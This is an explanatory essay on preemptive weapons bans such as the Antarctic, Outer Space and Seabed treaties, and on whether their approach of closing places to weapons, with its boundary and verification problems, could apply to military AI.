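# Preemptive weapons bans on places and on general-purpose technologies such as AI

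## What is a preemptive weapons ban, and what can it apply to?

A preemptive weapons ban, or preemptive prohibition, is an agreement among states to forbid a weapon or a military practice before it is in regular use. The clearest examples come from the Cold War, when states agreed to keep certain weapons out of Antarctica (Antarctic Treaty, 1959), out of orbit (Outer Space Treaty, 1967) and off the ocean floor (Seabed Treaty, 1971) before anyone had put them there. Some campaigners and researchers now want early limits on military uses of artificial intelligence (AI).

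All three treaties ban some or all military activity inside a defined area, but not outside it. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, bans placing a nuclear warhead in orbit but not keeping it on a missile in a silo. The treaty also does not prohibit launching ballistic missiles through space, as the Arms Control Association notes in *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*, and those missiles may carry nuclear warheads. Because the ban depends on where the weapon is, a state could sign the treaty without scrapping any missiles.

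Military AI has no fixed location that a ban could cover. The same program can run in a data centre, on a laptop or aboard a drone, and copying it from one to another may take minutes. A ban would have to apply to the software itself, to a function such as selecting targets, or to a use such as advising a president on a nuclear launch.

### The vocabulary of arms control

Bans are only one part of arms control. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) defines arms control as any agreement among states to control the research, development, production, fielding or employment of weapons, including their features, applications and delivery systems. Fielding means giving a system to military units for operational use. An agreement can apply at any of these stages. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is meant to stop the underlying technology from spreading. The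 bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions forbid states to make or stockpile the weapons but do not restrict the technology. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, capped weapon numbers. States can also show restraint without a written agreement, as the two superpowers did during the Cold War when they held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons on a tacit understanding.

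Verification means judging whether the parties are keeping an agreement. It can involve inspectors walking through a factory, or just each side's intelligence services watching the other.

A technology is dual use if it has both civilian and military applications, as rockets and uranium enrichment do. A general-purpose technology meets a stricter definition, which the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out in 1995. It has many uses across the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Electricity is the standard example. Lamberth and Scharre put AI in the same class and liken a ban on all military AI to nineteenth-century governments declaring "No industrialization." Governments of that era did try to control submarines, aircraft, poison gas and exploding bullets, with mixed results, but each of those was a particular application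 of engines or chemistry. Lamberth and Scharre therefore think a total ban on military AI is unworkable but a ban on some applications is possible.

### Three closed places

Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. It prohibits military bases, manoeuvres and nuclear tests south of 60 degrees South and provides for inspections. It had 58 parties as of January 2026, according to *Environment* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026).

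The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from space, including orbit. On the Moon and other celestial bodies, it also bans military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres of any kind. The treaty had 115 parties by June 2024.

The Seabed Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. The UN General Assembly approved the text by 104 votes to 2 in December 1970, and the treaty opened for signature in February 1971 (Federation of American Scientists, *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*).

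The three were not planned as a series. The historian Ryan Musto found that US officials first treated Antarctica as an isolated case, and that the Defense Department agreed to the treaty only if it set no precedent for outer space. Less than a year later, in September 1960, President Eisenhower proposed to the General Assembly that the principles of the Antarctic Treaty apply to space. The history in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* describes the Outer Space Treaty as the second of the "nonarmament" treaties, with some provisions modelled on the Antarctic text.

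The extension was still slow. Until 1963 the Soviet Union would not accept a deal on space unless the United States also gave up the foreign bases where it kept shorter-range missiles. It dropped that condition after the two countries signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. In 1969 President Nixon cited the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties when he asked for a seabed treaty that would "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start."

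The Defense Department had reason to worry, because a ban on weapons in one place did become an argument for a ban in the next. But these bans all applied to places, so the history is weaker evidence that the same rule can be extended to a technology.

### When arms control works

Lamberth and Scharre used historical cases to explain, in general, why agreements succeed or fail. They think an agreement is most likely to succeed when it is both desirable and feasible.

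A weapon's desirability to a state is its perceived military value weighed against its perceived horribleness. Horribleness covers cruel injuries, an inability to spare civilians, and effects that destabilise politics or tempt a rival to strike first. Lamberth and Scharre's main example is that states have largely renounced chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, which cause far more suffering, because nuclear weapons have more military value to the states that hold them. Fear of retaliation in kind also matters. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

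Feasibility has four parts:

- Clarity about what the agreement forbids. Complete bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances.
- The ability to comply. Britain and Germany entered the Second World War hoping to spare each other's cities, but in August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake, and the restraint collapsed.
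- The ability to verify that others comply, whether through inspectors or through a state's own intelligence.
- The number of states whose agreement is necessary. Two superpowers could settle most questions of Cold War arms control between themselves.

Whether a ban is legally binding matters less than one might expect. States broke binding treaties on poison gas in the First World War, and some informal arrangements have lasted.

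A weakness of this account is that value and horribleness are both matters of perception, so it is easy to infer after the event that a weapon states gave up can't have been worth much. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Scharre and Lamberth's longer study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), partly guards against this by pointing out that states mostly renounced chemical weapons even though they are useful. The mere threat of gas forces an enemy to fight in masks, which restrict sight and breathing and spoil the soldiers' aim. The study also reviews earlier criteria by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both rank a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the largest obstacle to controlling it. Watts adds that weapons already integrated into military operations tend to resist control, and Crootof adds that a narrow ban with a clear definition is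 more likely to work.

Watts's point about integration is the main argument for acting early, because armed forces do not depend on a weapon they have not received. But governments unsure of a new weapon's value may prefer not to rule it out, and those that want a ban may wrongly predict how the technology will develop.

Lamberth and Scharre list the preemptive bans that states have agreed to. These cover blinding lasers, biological weapons, the use of the environment as a weapon, nuclear weapons on the seabed or in space, and military bases in Antarctica or on the Moon. Antarctica, the Moon, outer space and the seabed are places, and what a treaty forbids there may be legal elsewhere. The bans on blinding lasers, biological weapons and environmental warfare apply to the weapon or practice everywhere. This distinction matters to anyone looking for a model for AI. A ban limited to a place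 avoids much of the forecasting problem, since a rule against nuclear weapons in orbit doesn't require predicting how warheads will evolve. States also give up little by accepting such a ban if they have no military plans for the place. The United States, for example, told the UN in 1963 that it had no intention of orbiting weapons of mass destruction.

### The place treaties as a model for AI

The best-known advocate of the Outer Space Treaty as a precedent for AI is Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind who now works at Cambridge University. Harding (2020), in *Lessons from history*, argued that the treaty counters the view that global agreement on AI is impossible, because rival superpowers concluded it in the middle of the Cold War, in conditions at least as dangerous as today's, about a technology whose future nobody could foresee. She considers its brevity a strength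 because the negotiators settled what they could and left the rest, so a framework was in place by the time anyone walked on the Moon. She also acknowledges the treaty's limits, since its negotiators did not expect spaceflight to become so cheap or private companies to take it up.

Harding is selective about which parts of the Cold War she borrows from. Her book *AI Needs You* (2024) draws on the space race and rejects the common comparison between AI and the atomic bomb. In an interview with the BCG Henderson Institute, a consulting firm's think tank, she called the nuclear arms control analogy counterproductive. This is in slight tension with her choice of treaty, whose main arms control provision is a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. She mostly borrows from the treaty's diplomacy, which combined political leadership, a shared principle and a short text agreed early. According to a review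 in the Morning Star, a British newspaper, the book also makes a narrower military comparison, setting the treaty beside the threat of lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.

The first doubt about Harding's proposal is its timing. Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation told Quartz that algorithms are already everywhere in business, as rockets in the 1960s were not. He also wanted a standing body that could revise the rules, because a one-time treaty would soon be out of date. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review essay on Harding's book and two others, Chesterman (2026) thinks she exaggerates when she calls AI a "blank sheet for global norms" like space in the mid-twentieth century. He points out that private interests drive space exploration today, which makes it a curious example of public control. Private interests also drive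 AI. Industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI index tracked in 2022. Chesterman suggests that the limits on weapons of mass destruction would have supported Harding's argument better.

Harding rejects that analogy, and it has other critics. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, reports that some experts consider arms control comparisons a distraction from what is new about AI. He partly agrees, because governments keep nuclear weapons tightly guarded, whereas companies lead in AI and much of what they make will be fairly easy to copy. But he thinks some things carry over, including the stigma attached to certain weapons and the habit of reciprocal risk reduction between rivals. McNamara writes about nuclear arms control in general, not about closing places to weapons, and most of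 this literature doesn't focus on that either. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) gives two treaties on nuclear missiles and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons as examples of agreements that researchers on military AI draw on, and none of these closes a place to weapons.

Harding and her critics are partly arguing about different things. Her history shows that hostile powers can agree early on a short text, but not that the text's central method, drawing a line around an empty area, has any equivalent for software. Khan's objection is strong against a treaty on AI as a whole but much weaker against a ban on one military use that no army has yet adopted.

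### Four tests

Each use of AI therefore needs its own comparison with a closed place, and four questions show where the two are similar and where they differ.

- Boundary: can the parties say where the banned thing begins and ends, so that each of them would sort a doubtful case the same way?
- Visibility: could other states see a breach, either from outside or through inspections they could realistically obtain?
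- Presence: who already has the thing or relies on it, and what would they give up?
- Deployment: which act turns something permitted into a violation?

Boundary and visibility correspond closely to clarity and verification in Lamberth and Scharre's account. Presence combines military value with the number of states that must agree, and includes Watts's point about weapons already in service. It also covers civilian users, who hardly figured in negotiations over the seabed or the Moon but would matter a great deal in any negotiations over AI.

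Their list has no direct counterpart to deployment, because for most weapons it is obvious what counts as deployment. The Outer Space Treaty forbids states to place, install or station the weapons it covers. The Seabed Treaty, in the text NTI reproduces, uses "emplant or emplace." Each verb describes moving a heavy object to a remote location, which takes time and a rocket or ship. Software can be deployed quickly and without such transport. Lamberth and Scharre warn that if the difference between a legal system and an illegal one lies in the code, a state could pass an inspection and install the banned version after the inspectors left.

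## How does a treaty draw the boundary of what it bans?

A weapons ban has to define what it forbids, and a ban on weapons in a particular place also has to define that place. The three Cold War treaties did this in different ways, and each left something vague, but the vagueness did little harm.

### Lines on a map

The Antarctic Treaty has the simplest boundary, the parallel of 60 degrees South. The line runs entirely through ocean, so no base can straddle it. Article VI of *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1961) explicitly includes ice shelves in the treaty area. States keep their ordinary high-seas rights inside the area, so a warship does not break the treaty merely by sailing south of the line.

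The Antarctic Treaty's ban is very broad and applies south of 60 degrees South. Article I reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and prohibits "any measures of a military nature." It lists bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and the testing of any type of weapon only as examples, so the ban also covers military activities that aren't listed. Article V also bans nuclear explosions for any purpose and the dumping of radioactive waste.

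The difficult cases in Antarctica concern soldiers more than weapons. The Antarctic Treaty lets armed forces send people and equipment there for scientific research or any other peaceful purpose, so whether an activity is legal depends on its purpose. For example, a navy icebreaker may resupply a research station but not survey sites for a naval base. The parties also agreed to announce military personnel and equipment in advance, which leaves less to argue about.

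Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bans weapons of mass destruction throughout outer space and sets a much stricter rule, close to the Antarctic one, for the Moon and other celestial bodies, which it reserves for peaceful purposes. It therefore permits a spy satellite or even a conventional weapon in orbit, but forbids testing that weapon on the Moon. According to the Arms Control Association, some analysts think the treaty's repeated references to peaceful purposes could exclude every kind of weapon from space. But Article IV applies the phrase "exclusively for peaceful purposes" only to celestial bodies, which weighs against this reading.

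On 16 June 1966 the United States submitted a draft of the Outer Space Treaty that covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, and the Soviet Union submitted one that covered all of outer space. The United States accepted the wider scope, according to the U.S. Department of State. This made the treaty's boundary harder to define. Anyone can tell whether a base stands on the Moon's surface, but outer space has no surface, and no article of the treaty fixes where it begins.

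States still have not agreed on where outer space begins. At the May 2025 session of the UN's Legal Subcommittee, where governments discuss space law, one delegation proposed a binding boundary no higher than 110 kilometres above sea level, according to the UN report on the session. Other delegations called any definition an unnecessary theoretical exercise, and some wanted the item removed from the agenda. The working group on the question was "not ready to take new decisions" and will next meet in 2027. The item was on the agenda again in April 2026, according to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' page *Legal Subcommittee* (2026).

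The Seabed Treaty takes its boundary from a 1958 convention on the law of the sea. Article II, in the Irish Department of Foreign Affairs' *Treaty on the Prohibition of the Emplacement of Nuclear Weapons* (1972), sets the boundary at the 12-mile outer limit of a coastal zone in that convention. Beyond that limit, the ban covers the ocean floor, the subsoil, and structures "specifically designed" to store, test or use the weapons.

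Closer to shore, if a country's territorial waters are three miles wide, as was common at the time, the ban does not apply to the seabed within three miles of its coast. Between three and 12 miles out, the country itself may place such weapons but other parties may not. A country that claimed territorial waters wider than 12 miles got no larger exemption.

NTI notes that coastal states worried about their rights during the negotiations. Under Article IV, nothing in the treaty supports or weakens any state's claim to the waters or seabed off its coast. The Antarctic Treaty leaves claims to Antarctic territory open in much the same way. In both cases, governments could agree on where to ban weapons without agreeing on who owned the area.

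### Why a blurred edge can be enough

The lack of an agreed line between air and space makes almost no difference to the space treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. If states adopted the 110-kilometre proposal, or a figure 20 kilometres lower, no warhead's legal status would change. Satellites fly well above both heights, because the air at 110 kilometres is still thick enough to bring them down quickly. The warhead of an intercontinental missile also climbs far above both, higher than many satellites, but it is legal because it falls back to Earth without going into orbit. A warhead's path determines whether it is legal, and telling an orbit from an arc doesn't require knowing where space starts.

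Governments that oppose a definition argue similarly. Some delegations told the Legal Subcommittee that space law has depended on an activity's function since space activities began, and that the lack of a boundary leaves no uncertainty about which rules apply.

A ban on all weapons in space would probably need a defined boundary, because states would have to decide whether it covered weapons on suborbital craft, which may fly close to the disputed heights where space begins. One delegation that favoured a boundary cited the growth of suborbital flights and high-altitude platforms. A treaty can leave its boundary vague when the banned act takes place far inside it and little of importance happens nearby, but new vehicles can change that.

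The Outer Space Treaty does not define "weapons of mass destruction," though the Arms Control Association reports a common understanding that the term includes nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States could argue about marginal cases, but the term clearly covered nuclear warheads, the weapon they were worried about.

A ban on weapons in a place is thus defined partly by location and partly by its description of the weapons, and the description can be less precise when the location settles more of what is banned. Testing any weapon on the Moon is illegal, for example, so nobody has to sort weapons into types. A general ban on military AI isn't limited to a place, so its boundary depends on how the treaty describes the technology.

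### "No AI" and "No industrialization"

The bluntest way to draw the boundary is to name the technique and ban AI in weapons, or all military AI. Lamberth and Scharre argue that a rule of "No AI" is less clear than a ban on all gas because people disagree about what counts as AI. They also compare it with a declaration of "No industrialization." Much industrial infrastructure was dual use, and they doubt that governments could have separated civilian from military industrialization even if they had wanted to.

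Lamberth and Scharre point out that governments had no difficulty defining submarines and aircraft when they tried to control them, or leaving civilian uses alone. The rules failed because of how the weapons worked in war. Maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew on board before sinking it. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. The 1907 Hague Convention prohibited the bombing of "undefended" cities, but its drafters did not foresee how weak air defences would be against bombers. Lamberth and Scharre think states might have controlled both weapons more effectively if the balance between attack and defence had developed differently.

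This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a general-purpose technology can't be regulated, but the history behind it includes a case that fits it badly. Before the First World War, states had outlawed poison gas only when it was delivered by projectiles. At the Second Battle of Ypres, German troops released chlorine from canisters, which was technically legal. The definition failed because it covered only one method of delivery, and the troops used another.

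Submarines and aircraft are also easy to define because each has a distinctive physical form. But a drone that picks its own targets may look exactly like one that a pilot steers by radio. Lamberth and Scharre's reply is therefore stronger for applications of AI that come with their own hardware than for those that consist only of code.

A ban on the technique would in any case forbid the wrong things. It would forbid software that predicts when an army truck will need repairs but miss a naval mine that explodes when its sensors match the sound of a passing ship, since such a mine can work with electronics much older than modern AI.

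### Capability and intended use

A rule could instead forbid any system with a particular capability, such as the ability to design a nerve agent. *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023), an article in the Canadian disarmament magazine *The Ploughshares Monitor*, describes how an AI model used to discover drugs suggested 40,000 possible biochemical weapons in six hours. Banning that capability would also take away a tool for finding medicines.

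A capability rule would also miss models that acquire the ability later. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper on the security risks of general-purpose AI models, stresses how cheap this can be. Developers first train a model on a large, varied dataset, at great expense, and can then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a much smaller, specialised one. A model that recognises objects in general might detect an adversary's missile movements after fine-tuning on satellite and sensor data. It would pass if inspectors tested it before the fine-tuning. A missile's range is fairly settled, but even a model's developers learn much of what it can do only by experiment.

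A ban based on intended use would spare the drug-discovery model, because its makers meant it for medicine. The ban on blinding lasers works this way. It covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and sets no limit on their power, so its drafters did not have to guess how laser technology would develop. Lamberth and Scharre count the ban as a success so far. Earlier treaties also have tests of intention. The Seabed Treaty's rule on structures uses the phrase "specifically designed" too, and the Antarctic Treaty's exception for military personnel depends on purpose.

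A test based on intended purpose is harder to apply to AI. A company that builds a laser to blind soldiers has a military purpose from the start, and its designs and tests are likely to reflect that. The Ploughshares Monitor points out that civilian AI developers know their products might have dual uses but do not design with those uses in mind. There may be no military intention until someone else adapts the product. A rule against AI intended for weapons would not cover a drug-discovery model that someone later used to look for poisons. A wider rule, against AI intended for armed forces, would cover even a program that helps army medics decide which of the wounded to treat first.

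### Function and inputs

A ban by function applies to what a system does in operation. The function usually proposed for a ban is selecting and attacking targets without human help, which defines autonomous weapons. Governments have long debated these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. A ban by function has a large advantage over the other approaches because it would barely affect civilian users. The same image-recognition model can be legal in a hospital and illegal in a missile.

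A plain ban on machines selecting and attacking targets would misclassify mostly military systems. For example, it would cover Aegis, the US Navy's missile-defence system, which crews can set to fire at incoming missiles automatically. Few people who want to ban autonomous weapons have this kind of ship defence in mind.

The rule would also miss many military uses of AI. Geist (2016), in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, argued that some of the riskiest do not select and engage their own targets. One example would be software that gave a government a false warning of attack. Donovan and AIP, two systems that Hickey describes as under test for battlefield assessment and planning, would also fall outside the rule if they only advised and a person gave the order. States could add functions to the list, but each addition would need its own definition.

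The remaining approach is to limit the chips or the compute (the number of operations) needed to train or run a model, regardless of what the system does. Compute can be counted, so the boundary of such a ban could be as exact as a parallel of latitude. But the amount of compute is a poor guide to how it is used. Hickey notes that the computing power a state sets aside for climate modelling could equally run simulations for military planning. A strict limit would restrict the climate model but not an armed drone with a small model on board, since a drone's size and weight leave little room for computing. A limit on compute could at best address the dangers of the largest models.

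### How general models blur the line

The drug-discovery model was a specialised tool and already had two uses. Hickey, who wrote his paper at OpenAI, focuses mainly on foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The "GPT" in his title stands for general-purpose technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and Hickey finds that foundation models lower it throughout development.

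Military AI is hard to separate from civilian AI by its inputs, because both can use the same data, algorithms and chips. Capabilities such as long-term planning and strategic awareness are also useful to both a general and a company, and a model with more general abilities is harder to class as military or civilian. Finished products are only slightly easier to classify. A customer-service chatbot can be used for psychological operations, and a program that organises deliveries for a retailer can do the same for an army.

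For the deployment stage, Hickey suggests using a ratio. If an improvement of *x* percent in civilian capabilities leads to an improvement of *y* percent in military ones, a *y*/*x* close to 1 means that the two are hard to tell apart. In July 2024 he judged the ratio to be low, because the models of the time were not reliable enough for many military settings, and he expected civilian advances to spread further into armed forces as such obstacles fell. He does not measure either quantity, so the ratio is more a way of framing the question than an estimate. Because the ratio can change, a boundary that works in one year may not work a few years later, even with the same wording.

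States have been able to leave the disputed edge of space undefined because very little flies near it. AI is general-purpose, so a vague boundary in an AI ban would leave it unclear whether the ban covered a great many systems. Hickey places many AI capabilities between the purely civilian and the purely military, including models that assist with research and development, and he expects scientific and engineering research to be among the hardest areas to divide.

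Some military uses are further from civilian ones. In 2024, drones used different models from those of the leading AI companies, because a drone mostly has to navigate and can't wait for an answer from a distant data centre. The Aegis missile defence system is a better example. According to Hickey, Vladimir Putin supported an American deployment of Aegis in the Black Sea in 2009 because it would not have been very effective against Russian missiles. Moscow could tell from the system's narrow capabilities that the target was Iran. A more general model might learn to track longer-range missiles, but the United States would probably still have to change the hardware to intercept them.

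### Drawing the line around the hardware

Hickey concludes that limits on weapons platforms are more workable than limits on AI models. He cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as a precedent. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and each side was confident that it could identify the other's missiles. Hickey's conclusion suits his employer, which makes models, but Lamberth and Scharre had made a similar suggestion the year before.

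States that feared swarms of small drones attacking people might want to ban only the drones with advanced software, but they would then have to say which software was too advanced. They could instead ban all armed small drones, however simple their programming. Several Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, although the parties were worried about the nuclear warheads that some of those missiles carried.

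A ban on small armed drones, defined by weight or size, would deliberately forbid more than it needs to. Armies would have to give up even the drones that a soldier steers by hand, which may be the ones they value most. In return, the parties would get a limit in kilograms or centimetres, and no software update could move a drone across it. But such a limit works only for physical objects, so it could not cover a program that runs in a command centre and advises on a nuclear launch.

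## Can other states see a violation?

A treaty can state clearly what it forbids, for example with a limit in kilograms or a parallel of latitude, but this helps little if nobody would notice a breach. During the Cold War, governments checked on each other mainly through "national technical means", their own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools usable without entering the other side's territory. When these did not show enough, the alternative was to let in inspectors, who usually see more than the treaty covers.

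### What inspections give away

Two rivals that both held back from arming could keep the same balance of power and spend far less, yet states rarely agree to do this. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this incomplete, because a state can prove that it is complying by giving the other side enough access to its territory. They argue that states refuse such access because inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how best to attack it.

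Coe and Vaynman set this out in a model in which one state might arm in secret and another tries to catch it. Leaving out a discount for the future, the first state will keep its word if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value that the deal saves the two states, which is the most a cheat can lose by breaking it. *G* is how much better off the cheat is if it succeeds than if it is caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of arming. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain. With invented values of 0.1 for λ, 10 for *S*, 50 for *G* and 1 for *k*, the other state must detect at least one attempt in three.

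The minimum detection rate, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement, rises if a state can arm faster or would gain more by arming. Access also has a maximum, the security requirement, above which the monitoring state would learn so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. If the minimum is above the maximum, no amount of inspection will satisfy both sides.

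After the 1991 Gulf War, for example, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but obstructed the inspectors who could have confirmed this. Most of the obstruction was at sites linked to Saddam Hussein's personal safety, such as his palaces and the offices of a security service that both hid the weapons programmes and guarded him. The United States was backing attempts to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide.

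Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that expose fewer secrets. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. It later concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself, because they would have let Soviet inspectors into its most sensitive factories. In the second round it proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the plant was banned without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

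According to Coe and Vaynman, the danger of inspection depends partly on what inspectors have to look for. Something small, or similar to a civilian product, requires closer inspection. The danger also depends on what other secrets are nearby. This helps explain why it is comparatively easy to ban weapons from an empty place. An inspector at a research station in Antarctica is thousands of kilometres from the owner's missile factories, and the Antarctic Treaty's ban on military bases keeps most military secrets out of the area.

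### Which technologies states can watch

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) turns this trade-off into a theory about technologies. It rates each technology on the distinguishability of its military and civilian uses and on its integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it.

Distinguishability has four attributes:

- Physical characteristics. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship has, but a microbe for a weapon may look the same as one for a vaccine.
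- Development pathways. Military and civilian versions may come from separate production lines or from the same one.
- Deployment patterns. In the 1970s the superpowers kept missiles in underground silos at isolated sites and launched civilian rockets from large centres above ground.
- Conversion speed. The longer it takes to turn a civilian product into a weapon, the more time other states have to notice.

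Integration has two attributes, the range of a technology's uses and its marginal cost, since cheap technologies spread further. It matters because inspections might reveal other information. An inspector checking that a civilian drone factory makes no armed drones could learn trade secrets about commercial drones and how many military drones the country could build in a war.

When distinguishability is low, states need to see more to detect a violation, and the states being checked lose more by revealing it if integration is also high. Combining the two ratings gives four zones.

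| Zone | Distinguishability | Integration | What Vaynman and Volpe expect | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive zone | High | Low | The technology itself creates few obstacles | 2, including long-range rockets after 1970 |
| Detection constraint | Low | Low | Intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities | 6, including nuclear technology |
| Disclosure constraint | High | High | States rely on their own intelligence or tightly limit inspections | 16, including ships and aircraft |
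| Dead zone | Low | High | States reject most or all forms of agreement | 5, including cyber weapons |

Inspections can work even when the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, as with nuclear technology. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on inspectors. States could tolerate them because a nuclear plant contains few secrets about the rest of the armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how, but they raised no concern about their country's other defences. Shipyards, by contrast, are full of secrets, but the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors because spies could easily recognise a battleship under construction.

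Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms. They counted five of them twice because those technologies changed so much over time, which made 29 episodes. They judged that 23 episodes strongly supported the theory, one moderately supported it and five were neutral. Three of the neutral episodes involved limits that the winners of a war imposed on the losers, where the role of the technology is hard to isolate.

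The result of 23 out of 29 is less decisive than it sounds, because it depends on how Vaynman and Volpe rated each case. They gave chemical technology and biotechnology since 1953 the same ratings: low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration. But they put chemicals in the detection zone and biotechnology in the dead zone. Those placements match the outcomes, since the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and the Biological Weapons Convention does not. They also rated fixed-wing aircraft as highly distinguishable from 1903 to 2020. Yet Coe and Vaynman quote British officials in 1921 on "the narrow line between commercial and military aviation," and argue that the difficulty of telling the two apart helped prevent limits on air forces between the wars. The theory is most convincing where a single technology moved from one zone to another and the outcome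 changed with it.

### Space before and after 1970

Space technology moved from the permissive zone to the dead zone in little more than a decade. In the years after Sputnik, the first satellite, each spacecraft had one of a few narrow uses, such as photographing enemy territory or taking scientific measurements. Military and civilian craft looked different and behaved differently in orbit. Declassified American intelligence reports show little concern about mistaking a scientific satellite for an armed one. A 1966 report on possible Soviet bombs in orbit concluded that "it would be extremely difficult to conceal such a program."

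The superpowers agreed to the Outer Space Treaty in 1967 without inspection of satellites. The treaty provides for visits to installations on the Moon, but American officials decided that their own intelligence was good enough for monitoring weapons in orbit. Satellites also had so few uses that neither side gave up much by accepting a limit on arming them.

In the 1970s both conditions changed. The two countries built space stations, and the United States developed the Space Shuttle. These craft could dock with other objects, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. American officials feared that the Soviet Union would destroy satellites under cover of peaceful docking, and Soviet officials feared that the Shuttle could attack their satellites or even drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. Armed forces had also begun to use satellites for navigation, surveillance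 and guiding weapons, and by the 1980s shipping companies and surveyors were using commercial ones.

The superpowers discussed limits on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, but the talks failed each time. In the first round, President Carter wanted a ban that the United States could verify, but his officials recognised that this would be hard because so many spacecraft could double as weapons. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The United States refused because it regarded the Shuttle as civilian, but it struggled to find a way to prove that the Shuttle would never attack a satellite.

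The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons was impossible to verify, because some systems built for other missions could attack satellites. Inspections might have helped, but the administration considered them an unacceptable risk because of the information they would reveal. American officials still held this view in the last round of talks, even though they accepted inspections of missiles in the INF Treaty during the same years.

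Other scholars blame the failures on politics, especially worsening relations at the end of the 1970s. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the first talks stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. In June 1979 the same two governments signed SALT II, a treaty on long-range missiles, which by then were easy to tell apart from civilian rockets. This comparison is the best evidence that the technology mattered, though politics may also have contributed. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's summary, uncertainty caused by events such as a change of leader can make rivals more willing to agree.

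Missiles became easier to control between 1964 and the early 1970s. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch pads for missiles and space flights. The United States wanted to inspect both kinds of site, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and space rockets had become much larger, so the United States stopped asking for inspections. Vaynman and Volpe credit the change in the rockets, while Coe and Vaynman, in their earlier article, credit better spy satellites. The explanations are compatible, since monitoring missiles by satellite requires both a satellite that can see silos and silos that look different from launch pads.

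Banning weapons from a place doesn't guarantee that other states can see a violation. The 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit was still in force in 1979, but the equipment that states sent into space had changed. The ban worked in 1967 partly because there was so little in orbit to confuse with a weapon. The superpowers might have found the same treaty much harder to agree on ten years later.

### Why software is hard to inspect

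AI has most of the features that space technology acquired after 1970, in a stronger form. Lamberth and Scharre point out that other states may be able to see the sensors on an autonomous vehicle, but not the algorithm that uses the sensor data.

Missile inspectors also had to tell apart weapons that looked the same. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how they distinguished two Soviet missiles, the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed, by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, argue that no comparable measurement yet exists for AI. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is doing from its internal structure, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts in general would accept as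 conclusive.

Even a perfect inspection could soon be out of date, because a state can change the code after the inspectors leave. Building a new missile or enrichment plant takes far longer and is much harder to hide. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that can arm quickly needs closer monitoring. For software, this could mean constant monitoring, which would also reveal much more about the system.

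Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control AI will face insurmountable obstacles. They expect military AI to look like civilian AI from the outside, with any sign of its purpose hidden in the code. They also expect AI to spread so widely through armies and economies that states will not let rivals examine it.

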